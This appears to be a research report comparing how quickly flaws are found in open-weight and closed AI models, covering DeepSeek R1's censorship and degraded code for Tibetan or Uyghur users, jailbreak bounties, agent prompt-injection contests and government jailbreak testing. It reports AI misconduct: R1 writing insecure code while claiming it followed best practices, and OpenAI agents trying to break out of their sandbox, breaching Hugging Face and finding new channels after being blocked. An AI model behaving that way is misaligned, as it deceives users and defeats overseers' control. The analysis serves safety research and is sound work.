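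In one example, R1 wrote sound code to process payments until the researchers added that it was for a financial institution in Tibet. The new code had secret values written directly into it, handled customers' data unsafely and contained errors that would have stopped it from running. R1's output still included a claim that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In a follow-up test, R1 built a website for a Uyghur community group without a working login system, so anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts. The researchers repeated this test several times and found severe flaws in every version. The flaws were milder when they asked for a football fan club's website instead.

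R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while the Western models almost never refused. In these cases, R1's reasoning often contained a detailed plan and sometimes parts of the program, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. CrowdStrike called this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the raw model refused with no outside filter.

The refusals are stronger evidence than the Tibet figure. Each setting produced 250 answers, so the 27.2% rate for Tibet means 68 were vulnerable, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the normal rate also comes from 250 answers and the answers are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 30 comparisons. CrowdStrike could make 120 such comparisons, so it would probably have seen a few gaps this large even if the phrases had no effect. The effects appeared for several groups that Beijing considers sensitive,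 which is more persuasive, but CrowdStrike gave an exact vulnerability rate for only one of these settings.

The judge's mistakes are a smaller worry. If it made the same mistakes for every setting, they would tend to hide a real difference. But they could create a false one if the judge scored code more harshly for mentioning Tibet or Uyghurs. A human check of 85 answers, spread over so many settings, couldn't rule that out.

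CrowdStrike said it didn't know why the code got worse and thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to sabotage it. The company suggested that training to follow the party's values might have taught R1 to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, which made its behaviour worse in general. This would be a form of emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had found in GPT-4o.

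That is plausible, but CrowdStrike didn't test it. The effect could also have arisen without any political training, if R1's training data contained poorer code near these words. Because the weights are public, researchers could compare R1's activations on the Tibet prompts and on ordinary ones. Open weights also helped CrowdStrike rule out DeepSeek's filters as the cause, though it could have found the effect through prompts alone.

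### Comparisons with models from other countries

Evidence from one company's model can't show whether Chinese developers in general release more censored models. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, published in 2026, political scientists Jennifer Pan of Stanford and Xu Xu of Princeton compared how four Chinese models and five American ones answered 145 questions about Chinese politics. They asked each model every question 100 times, each in a separate conversation, though they couldn't reach 100 with Ernie Bot at every setting.

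| Model | Developed in | Refused in Chinese | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% | 8% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% | 22% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% | Between 8% and 22% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% | 8% |
| GPT and Llama models | United States | 0% to 3% | 6% to 10%, GPT models only |

An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the main facts. Some of these answers disputed the question, such as one that said there was no official information that Wei Jingsheng was a democracy activist. Others avoided the point, such as a description of internet regulation that didn't mention that the government blocks websites. Others included made-up facts, as when one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

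Pan and Xu tested other explanations for the gap between Chinese and American models. The models refused less in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the gap, which suggests that Chinese training data wasn't the whole cause. The gap nearly closed on 30 less sensitive questions about China, which it shouldn't have if the Chinese models were just less capable. ChatGLM, the least censored of the four, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This fits the idea that regulation caused the censorship, but ChatGLM also had academic origins, and Pan and Xu say that their study can't establish a cause.

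The researchers used only prompts, so they didn't need the weights. Pan and Xu had written their questions in June 2023, 19 months before DeepSeek released R1. Anyone with such a list could have run it on R1 the day the model came out.

Some American models have this problem too. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favourable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Their developers aren't subject to Chinese content rules in the same way, so the difference more likely comes from the Chinese text the models were trained on.

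A smaller study found the opposite pattern for some Chinese models. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) tested 17 models on ten questions about Taiwan. DeepSeek's chat model passed five in Chinese but only one in English, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 each passed one fewer in English than in Chinese. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, thought this suggested deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners. Ten questions are far too few to support that, and a one-question difference means little. Models also had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty to pass, so the score partly measures agreement with one side of a dispute.

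### Censorship that looks like safety

A model that censors political subjects can score well on a safety test. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state campaigns, and counted a refusal as a good result. But a model might refuse because it detects a propaganda campaign, or because it avoids any mention of Taiwan.

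In July 2026, the researchers distinguished between these possibilities using two more sets of 50 claims. One set contained uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and the other contained well-documented claims critical of China, such as that it had detained large numbers of Uyghurs. They asked for posts about each claim in four ways.

| Model | Wrote posts on uncontroversial facts | Wrote posts critical of China |
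|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% |

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.AI, treated requests to criticise China and requests to state uncontroversial facts almost alike, so not all Chinese models behave like DeepSeek's. Claude Opus 5 wrote the fewest posts on uncontroversial facts of any model in the table, but it was more willing to criticise China than to repeat those facts, so its caution doesn't look like censorship on Beijing's behalf.

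A filter on the servers of Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, blocked 55 of the 200 critical requests before the model could answer. Excluding those requests, the model still wrote only about a third of the posts, so the filter explains some of the gap but not most of it.

The comparison isn't perfect, because criticism of a government is more controversial than who hosted the Olympics. GPT-5.6 Sol also dropped by 18 points, which may reflect ordinary caution about disputed subjects. A third set, with documented criticism of other governments, would have shown how much of each drop was specific to China. The researchers didn't need the weights for this test, because they reached all the models through a commercial service.

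### Organising and criticising

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a better control in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. In September 2026, 20 months after R1's release, they tested ten newer and older models with requests that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. For example, a request might concern a petition in Beijing in one version, in Washington in another, and in an invented town in a third.

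They also varied whether the user wanted help expressing a political opinion or organising people. Both kinds of request included versions that supported the government and versions that opposed it, and all the activities were lawful and peaceful. The design follows research by Pan and others on Chinese social media, which found that censors often tolerated criticism but removed posts that could help people act together.

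| Share of requests refused in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign country | Invented place | Organising people | Expressing an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% | 59.7% | 32.6% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% | 48.6% | 5.6% |

The Chinese models were more than three times as likely to refuse to help with a political activity when it took place in China rather than elsewhere. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. Only the place had changed, so a general tendency to refuse political requests can't explain the difference.

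The models also refused requests that involved organising more often than requests for opinions, whichever side they favoured. Refusals rose from 23.6% for opinions to 53.7% for organising among requests that supported the government, and from 41.7% to 65.7% among those that opposed it. When the activity wasn't political, organising raised refusals by only eight percentage points.

The pattern resembles what researchers had found in human censorship, but the models applied it less selectively, refusing about 42% of requests that merely criticised a government. They could usually distinguish criticism from organising, however. When Liu and colleagues asked them to classify the requests instead of helping with them, three of the four Chinese models did so without refusing, and they correctly labelled 95% of the criticism as not involving organising.

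In Chinese, the models more often avoided the request without openly refusing. They sent the user to official channels or gave heavily qualified help in 23% of political answers, compared with 2% in English. As in Naseh and colleagues' test of R1, counting only refusals would understate how restricted the models are.

American models had a weaker version of both patterns, so neither is unique to China. Liu and colleagues also found that the overall gap between Chinese and American models depended heavily on which models they included. The gap was larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but that difference disappeared when they left out two permissive American models. Comparisons within each model are more reliable because they don't depend on that choice.

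The researchers needed only prompts for all of this, and they counted a block by a company's filter as a refusal, so they couldn't tell how much of the censorship would remain in a downloaded copy. The smaller gap for Llama and Qwen2.5 suggests that some of it can be in the weights, but those models are older and much smaller. An outsider could check how much remains in any of the Chinese models with public weights by running the same requests on their own hardware and comparing the answers with those from the developer's service.

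## How quickly are flaws found in closed models?

Specialists who test a closed model usually need only hours to find a serious way past its safeguards, and they often find one before the public can use the model. A few companies have made this harder for a few kinds of misuse. It is much harder to learn how many flaws testers found, when they found them, and whether the company fixed them.

Much of the evidence is measured in hours of work, which don't convert easily into the time from release to first report. A jailbreak that takes an expert seven hours to find could become public on launch day, a year later or never.

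### Who gets to look

The developer's own staff look first, and they now automate much of the search. According to NeuralTrust, a security company summarising OpenAI's account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 80 years on a single processor. A universal jailbreak is a method that works across most harmful requests in a domain, such as biological weapons. It is much more useful to an attacker than one that produces a single harmful answer, because building a weapon takes many steps and the attacker needs help with most of them.

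Developers also invite outside specialists to test their models, and these specialists may get more access than any customer. For Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, OpenAI gave the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio two unfinished versions and a third without the usual guardrails, and switched off its filters for biological content. The security company Irregular tested the model's hacking ability. These tests measure what a model could do if its safeguards failed, but not how hard it is to make them fail.

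Government institutes do both kinds of test. The largest is Britain's AI Security Institute, which has studied more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that it has roughly 100 employees and £360 million of government money, and that its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million for the year. The institute describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, so its early access depends on the companies' consent.

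Selected customers may come next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) mentions feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 to a smaller group of trusted partners because the US government had asked for a limited preview. Some companies also run bug bounties, which pay people for the flaws they report. Everyone else gets the finished product, usually with all its filters on, and can do little more than send it prompts.

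Flaws that invited testers find before release don't count as outside findings, but they still matter when comparing closed models with open ones. If the company fixes such a flaw before launch, users are never exposed to it, and it may never be publicly reported.

### Two tests of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how long a crowd takes to break one defence. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters placed around Claude. Each filter is a language model trained on artificial examples that follow a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks Claude's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

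For the first test, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties. It picked 405 people from 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively participated over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours on it, with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417.

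Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When the researchers required roughly the full detail, no report met the standard on more than five questions, and the best participant reached six by combining several reports.

One report seemed to succeed, but Sharma and colleagues traced it to a mistake in the installation that let a short stretch of text through after the filter had flagged it. They did not count it as a failure of the classifiers, although the distinction would not have mattered to an attacker. The prototype was also too strict to sell, since it refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

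Anthropic then built a more practical version, which raised refusals of ordinary requests by only 0.38 percentage points. It invited the public to attack a demonstration of this version from 3 to 10 February 2025, this time with eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people took part, held more than 300,000 conversations and spent about 3,700 hours, an average of 11 hours each.

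For the first five days, no entrant got through all eight questions. Four did on the sixth and seventh days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another was borderline. The company had announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 on 5 February, three or four days before these successes. It eventually paid the four a total of $55,000.

| | Bounty on the prototype | Public demonstration |
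|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, chosen from applicants | 339, open to anyone |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | Ten | Eight |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, and one borderline |

One success in one test and none in the other is too little evidence to conclude that the second version was weaker, or that opening the test to everybody made the difference. Suppose both systems were equally strong and people found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours would then be e^(−4,720/3,700), or about 28%.

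Conditions in the demonstration also favoured the attackers. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try the instructions in a laboratory to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have updated them and watched for suspicious accounts.

The six or seven days show how quickly a few hundred motivated people can search a closed system for flaws, without access to the weights, when the company invites them, pays them and gives them feedback. Both tests used experimental systems that Anthropic had set up for people to attack, so these times do not measure how long a first report would take for a product in ordinary use.

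Anthropic has continued to use both paid attackers and specialists. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) credit HackerOne with supporting tests of a later version and thank the British and American institutes and the non-profit FAR.AI for attacking it.

### A competition with 1.8 million attacks

The security company Gray Swan ran a much larger test from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Its targets were AI agents, which use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models from eight developers. The British institute sponsored the competition along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and coordinated the judging with its American counterpart.

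Contestants tried to make the agents break their rules in 44 simulated situations, for example by disclosing a patient's medical records to somebody else. They didn't know which model they were attacking. The prize fund was $171,800.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about one in 29. Every model broke its rules at least once for every kind of misbehaviour tested. The organisers' main measure, the success rate per session rather than per attempt, averaged 12.7%. It was 5.7% when contestants wrote to the agent directly and 27.1% when they used indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a document.

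Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which were not in the competition. When the organisers collected 4,700 of the best attacks into a test, most models failed in nearly every situation within 10 to 100 tries. They chose attacks already known to work, so these rates are higher than a newcomer would get. But the results mean that a new closed model can have a serious flaw that people found months earlier in a different model, and outsiders can find it just by trying the old attack again.

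Resistance to attack also depended little on how capable a model was. In the competition's data, capability, measured by a set of hard science questions, accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so a company can't rely on its next model being safer just because it is more capable.

Some of the 22 models were not yet on sale, so contestants found flaws in them before release. The public couldn't read the results until July, more than three months after the competition ended, but the developers who sponsored it could have learned of the flaws much sooner.

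A second competition tested 13 models, including open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba as well as closed ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate of 3.2% was close to the earlier contest's 3.4%, but the tasks, models and types of attack had changed, so the similar rates don't show that security was unchanged.

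Gray Swan has since held these contests regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. It also describes a three-week public bounty on agents as companies sell them, which Reflection was sponsoring with other developers. Paid outsiders therefore now test leading closed models repeatedly, not only at launch.

### From ten minutes to seven hours

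The UK AI Security Institute has the longest record of how much work it takes to break a closed model. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that staff had found a universal jailbreak for every system they had tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

The time required had grown, however. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart. Breaking the earlier one took 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, while breaking the later one took more than seven hours and a new attack. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said in a talk that month that the improvement was much narrower than this comparison might suggest. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that breaking a single model took about five hours for requests related to biological weapons but only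 about 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

| Model | Kind of misuse | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading models | Biological | 10 minutes |
| Later model, released six months afterwards | Biological | Over 7 hours |
| One model in the 2025 talk | Biological | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours |
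| GPT-5.6, 2026 | Cyberattacks | Hours, for some of the jailbreaks |

Davies attributed the gains to companies' investment in particular defences, such as Anthropic's classifiers. Companies had concentrated on biological weapons, so a developer could accurately report that its model was very secure against these while people on social media were getting other harmful answers from it the same day. He also found large differences between companies, with recent models taking from 30 minutes to five hours.

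Expert hours are a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged. They depend on who the experts are, and his team had spent two years developing techniques. The UK AI Security Institute expected a novice to need far longer. A team with a collection of attacks may also break a new model quickly because it did most of the work on earlier models.

The 2026 results also cover cyberattacks. The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had specified, including multi-step tasks. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

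The defences around the newest models may be stronger. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its own set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI ran this test itself, using a fixed set of attacks, while the institute's staff adapt their attacks to each system they test. In February 2026 they announced an automated way to generate universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

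Meanwhile, the possible damage from each jailbreak has grown. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both completed the institute's hardest simulated attack on a company network. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours to complete the simulation, which the institute's staff had spent five months building. The staff ran the test without the usual safeguards and with nobody defending the network, so it gives an idea of what an attacker might gain from a jailbreak but doesn't measure how long jailbreaking either model would take.

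### What people find after launch

Independent researchers with ordinary access can also break some closed models quickly and cheaply. In July 2026, FAR.AI combined more than 60 publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks and ran them against each of four closed models. FAR.AI called an attack universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives the results.

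| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Over $14,200 |

Human skill considerably increased the number of successes. Two thirds of the attacks were random combinations of techniques, and experts designed the rest. The random attacks produced only 63 of the universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 of those for Gemini. The experts' attacks were also much more likely to work in three or more domains.

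FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, although the British institute had found one in every round before the launch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had blocked the attacks that the institute reported, and FAR.AI used only known techniques, while the institute's staff will spend hours inventing new ones. FAR.AI calls its standard a minimum. Passing it means that a model resists attacks other people have already published, which Grok and Gemini failed to do.

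FAR.AI is a non-profit but not a complete outsider, since it had tested classifiers for Anthropic. Its ranking also doesn't show how soon after each release somebody could first have found these jailbreaks. The low cost suggests that a determined person could have done so almost immediately.

Companies that sell AI security often claim to have broken a new model on or near launch day. For example, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes* (2026), a press release from the Seoul company AIM Intelligence, announced that the company's researchers had obtained instructions for making chemical and biological weapons from Anthropic's new model. It appeared on 11 February, five days after the release date it gives for the model. The speed is believable, given how quickly the British team has broken other models. But the company benefits from the attention, and alarming text may be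 too inaccurate to use, so the claim is weak evidence that Claude gave dangerous help.

Institutes with early access can also publish soon after a launch. The British institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026, according to The Indian Express. The findings concerned what the model could do. Anthropic had not made Mythos public, so ordinary users couldn't have tested it. The institute could publish so quickly because it had access that almost nobody else outside the United States had.

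Ordinary users can find flaws just as quickly when the flaws appear in everyday conversation. Many people noticed the flattery in OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update within days, without any special technique.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 an outside organisation noticed a closed system's misbehaviour before the developer knew its full extent. The organisation was the victim of an attack and had not been testing the model.

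Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes an intrusion that an autonomous AI system carried out from start to finish. The system reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI tools. This is probably the incident that Zuckerberg cited in his August essay as an example of open models helping defenders.

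Hugging Face didn't know whose system had breached it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability internally. According to a timeline by the security company Rescana, they tried to break out of their isolated environment on 9 July and entered Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on 13 July, and OpenAI found supporting evidence in its logs on 18 and 19 July.

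An outsider detected and disclosed the intrusion first, but OpenAI already knew about related behaviour. The contents list of OpenAI's technical report on the incident refers to agents using Artifactory, a system for storing software packages, to communicate with each other in unexpected ways in May. It also refers to agents compromising Artifactory in early July and causing an outage. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the agents from posting messages after an internal incident on 4 July, and that the agents then found another way to post them.

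The public knew none of this when Hugging Face made its disclosure. If OpenAI had described the behaviour in May, other companies might have looked for signs of similar agents, although nobody can say whether a warning would have prevented the intrusion. Even after OpenAI accepted responsibility, its first account was brief. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts at the end of July in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published a longer technical report in August.

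This case differs from a jailbreak because no user was trying to get harmful help. The agents were also running inside OpenAI rather than in a product that customers could try. Outsiders could observe only the effects, and the logs used to identify the cause belonged to OpenAI. With the model's weights, researchers might have been able to study its tendencies in their own labs, but Hugging Face couldn't have used the weights to find out who was running the agents.

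### What closed access hides

Invited testers often know more than they publish. The British institute's comparison of 10 minutes with seven hours doesn't name the two models, and The Indian Express describes its staff extracting instructions for a biological weapon from a chatbot that the reporters agreed not to identify. This discretion is reasonable, since a detailed report could help an attacker. But a customer choosing between two companies can't use a result that doesn't name the model, and a rival developer can't easily check whether its own model has the same flaw.

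Davies said that from the outside "it's actually pretty hard to track what's happening with jailbreaking". The evidence is spread over company documents, academic papers and boasts on social media, which often conflict. A count of public reports misses flaws that testers report only to the developer, so it probably understates how soon and how often people find flaws in closed models.

Repairs are also hard to check. After the institute broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated its safety system several times, but according to The Decoder the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked. If a government team with early access can't confirm a repair, a university researcher has little chance. A company can change a filter on its servers without changing the model's name or telling anyone. When an attack stops working, an outsider may not be able to tell whether the company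 fixed the underlying weakness, blocked one particular wording, or stopped it by accident while changing something else.

Two people testing the same closed model may see different behaviour. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to accounts it considers higher risk, and says it trained GPT-6 Astra to adjust its behaviour for users flagged this way. This is a sensible defence against attackers, but a researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests may end up testing a more cautious system than a new user would get.

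The restrictive terms of service that Hall and colleagues described discourage some people from looking for flaws. Bounties and public demonstrations temporarily permit testing, but the company decides who takes part, what they may attack and how they should report what they find. Anthropic turned away about half of the applicants for its first test and asked participants in the second to follow its disclosure policy. Researchers outside such programmes may have no legal protection.

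Developers don't yet have a common way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, so even honest public reports are hard to compare. The Frontier Model Forum, a group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has proposed one for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and asked for comments by 21 December 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the proposal scores a jailbreak from zero to three on each of four points: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The last score would be especially useful for comparing open and closed models if companies published it with the date somebody first found the flaw.

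## Were flaws found faster in open-weight models than in closed ones?

There is no good evidence that outsiders find flaws faster in open-weight models overall. When ordinary prompts expose a flaw, people have often reported it within days, in both open and closed models. Open weights have probably mattered more for flaws that take gradients, activations or retraining to find, because outsiders usually couldn't look for those flaws in closed models.

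Nobody seems to have published a study comparing how soon after release people reported flaws in open-weight and closed models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025) notes that outside developers have a harder time discovering flaws in closed models, but a popular closed model can make up for this with more testers, so its flaws aren't necessarily found later. Cisco tested open models in 2025 and closed ones in 2026, but it measured how often attacks worked, not when somebody first discovered them.

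### Three measures of discovery

Time to first report is the easiest measure to collect, because it needs only two dates. Expert hours to a given failure measures how long skilled testers must work to reach a specified result, such as a universal jailbreak. The third measure, the share of a model's existing flaws found by a given date, is the closest to the claim in Linus's law but the hardest to estimate.

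The time to a first report depends on how much testing people do as well as on how easy the flaw is to find. If people test a model for a total of *H* hours a day, and each hour has a small chance *r* of exposing a certain flaw, the average wait is about 1/(*Hr*) days. Suppose a popular closed model gets 10,000 hours of testing a day and the flaw takes an average of 20,000 hours to find. The average wait is then about two days. If an open model gets 500 hours a day and access to the weights cuts the work to 4,000 hours, the average wait is about eight days. In this invented example, access to the weights makes each tester five times as productive, but testers still find the closed model's flaw first on average.

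Weak safeguards also raise *r*. If people break an open model in a day, the reason may be their access to the weights or the developer's limited safety training. Adjusting for this is difficult because testers disagree about which models are weak. Conley and Chang found that the ranking of the closed models they tested changed when they switched from single messages to conversations.

The average time taken to find flaws leaves out those that nobody has found. Suppose two models have ten flaws each. Outsiders find four in the open model after an average of 10 days, and eight in the closed model after an average of 40. Discovery appears four times faster in the open model, although most of its flaws are still undiscovered.

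The first public report may also come long after the first discovery. *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts shared online, found that prompts typically appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached other websites an average of 23 days later. One family of prompts took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit. Some users asked others not to post their prompts publicly, to avoid detection. With closed models, the developer or its invited testers may have known of a flaw for months and never published it.

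Sometimes people know about a flaw before the model exists. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reports that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. The time to first report was effectively zero, and anyone with access to DeepSeek's API could have used the jailbreak. When a jailbreak carries over like this, a short time to first report mostly reflects work on the earlier model.

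Measuring speed in expert hours removes some of the effect of popularity, but not the effects of skill, preparation or choice of target. Roe and colleagues still thought gpt-oss-20b was exceptionally robust to prompting after about 15 hours, while the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six. These times don't show that the open model was harder to break, because the institute's staff had years of practice and the two teams were trying to do different things.

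To estimate the share of flaws found, researchers need to know how many flaws there are. They can estimate this by comparing what two independent teams find. Suppose one team finds 40 flaws and another finds 30, including 12 that the first team also found. The second team caught 30% of the first team's flaws, so it probably caught about 30% of all flaws, which gives a total of about 100. Together the teams found 58 different flaws, or about 58% of the total.

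This estimate is too optimistic if both teams start from the same public collection of jailbreaks, because they might miss the same unusual flaws. If they had 24 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 50, and the 46 distinct flaws they found would appear to be 92% of it. It is also unclear what counts as one flaw. A jailbreak that works in a thousand wordings could be one flaw or a thousand, whereas Ozment and Schechter could trace each OpenBSD vulnerability to particular lines of code.

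### DeepSeek-R1, day by day

DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025 and made the model available through its website and API the same day (DeepSeek, 2025). The table measures time from that date.

| Days after release | Date | What people reported | Access they used |
|---|---|---|---|
| −61 | 20 November 2024 | Political refusals and easy jailbreaks in a preview of R1 | DeepSeek's chat website |
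| 3 at most | 23 January 2025 | Answers that followed the Chinese government's position | The chat website and a smaller downloaded version |
| 11 | 31 January 2025 | Cisco's jailbreaks for all 50 harmful requests | Prompts |
| 11 | 31 January 2025 | A list of topics that R1 seemed to treat as forbidden | Control over the start of R1's reasoning |
| About 120 | May 2025 | Systematic evidence that R1 censored answers without DeepSeek's servers | Weights |
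| 240 | 17 September 2025 | First press coverage of CrowdStrike's finding about insecure code | Prompts |
| 304 | 20 November 2025 | CrowdStrike's detailed results | Prompts to R1, run from its weights |

The first reports of flaws in DeepSeek's reasoning model came two months before anyone could download the weights. SiliconANGLE's *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek's newest model surpasses OpenAI's o1 in 'reasoning' tasks* (2024) covered the preview on the day DeepSeek announced it. People could use it only on the company's website, and free accounts were limited to 50 messages a day. Users had already noticed that it wouldn't discuss Tiananmen Square or a possible invasion of Taiwan, and one had got it to explain how to make methamphetamine.

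R1 was in effect a closed model during its preview, and outsiders found two of its best-known problems on the first day. The released version may have differed from the preview, but it had the same two problems, which outsiders had already found without the open weights.

That week, Sherwood News reporter Jon Keegan asked the hosted version of the released model about the treatment of Uyghurs. In *A free, powerful Chinese AI model just dropped*, he reported that its reasoning included the line "my guidelines require me to present China's official stance". The article had appeared by 23 January, when the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted another line of that reasoning on his blog. Four days later, Meyer (2025) reported the censorship in Fortune's *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*.

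Keegan could read the reasoning because DeepSeek showed it to everyone who used the website. A company can show or hide reasoning in its own app whether or not it publishes the weights.

He also ran a smaller version of R1 on his laptop. It refused to discuss Tiananmen Square and described the camps for Uyghurs as a "controversial vocational education and training program", an early hint that some of the censorship didn't depend on DeepSeek's servers. But he asked only a few questions of one small model, and Naseh and colleagues later found very little censorship in the small versions. They needed about four months to test the full model properly. Outsiders therefore took three days to find the censorship in the weights if the laptop test is enough evidence, and 120 days if it isn't.

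Cisco published its test on 31 January, as Fortune reported two days later. *Auditing AI Bias* (Rager and Bau, 2025), also published on 31 January, describes how prefilling R1's reasoning got it to list forbidden subjects. In English it listed Tiananmen Square, Falun Gong and several independence movements, while in Chinese it gave broader categories, such as any misconduct by the Chinese government or the Communist Party.

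Rager and Bau praised DeepSeek for releasing the model in a way that allowed this kind of audit, but cautioned that they didn't yet understand how the lists related to the model's behaviour. Rager and other colleagues addressed that question in a larger study published in May. Researchers therefore had a useful lead from the weights within 11 days, but took several more months to confirm it.

They also noticed that publishing such methods lets a developer train its next model to resist the audit without fixing the behaviour. If that happens, a longer time to first report could mean that the flaw is better hidden.

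CrowdStrike's finding took longest, and its date is disputable. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, shows that the press was covering an earlier version of the experiment by 17 September, 64 days before the detailed report. Anyone could have sent R1 the same prompts in January, with or without the weights. The delay probably had less to do with access than with how few people would think to check whether mentioning Tibet makes a program less secure.

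VentureBeat lists CrowdStrike's result alongside other problems outsiders found at DeepSeek, including an exposed database and security holes in its iPhone app. The database and app flaws were ordinary computer security failures that would have been just as serious if R1 had been closed, so they don't belong in a count of flaws used to test open weights.

### gpt-oss and GPT-5

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5, a closed model, on 7 August. Comparing them avoids some obvious confounders, since the same company trained them and released them in the same week.

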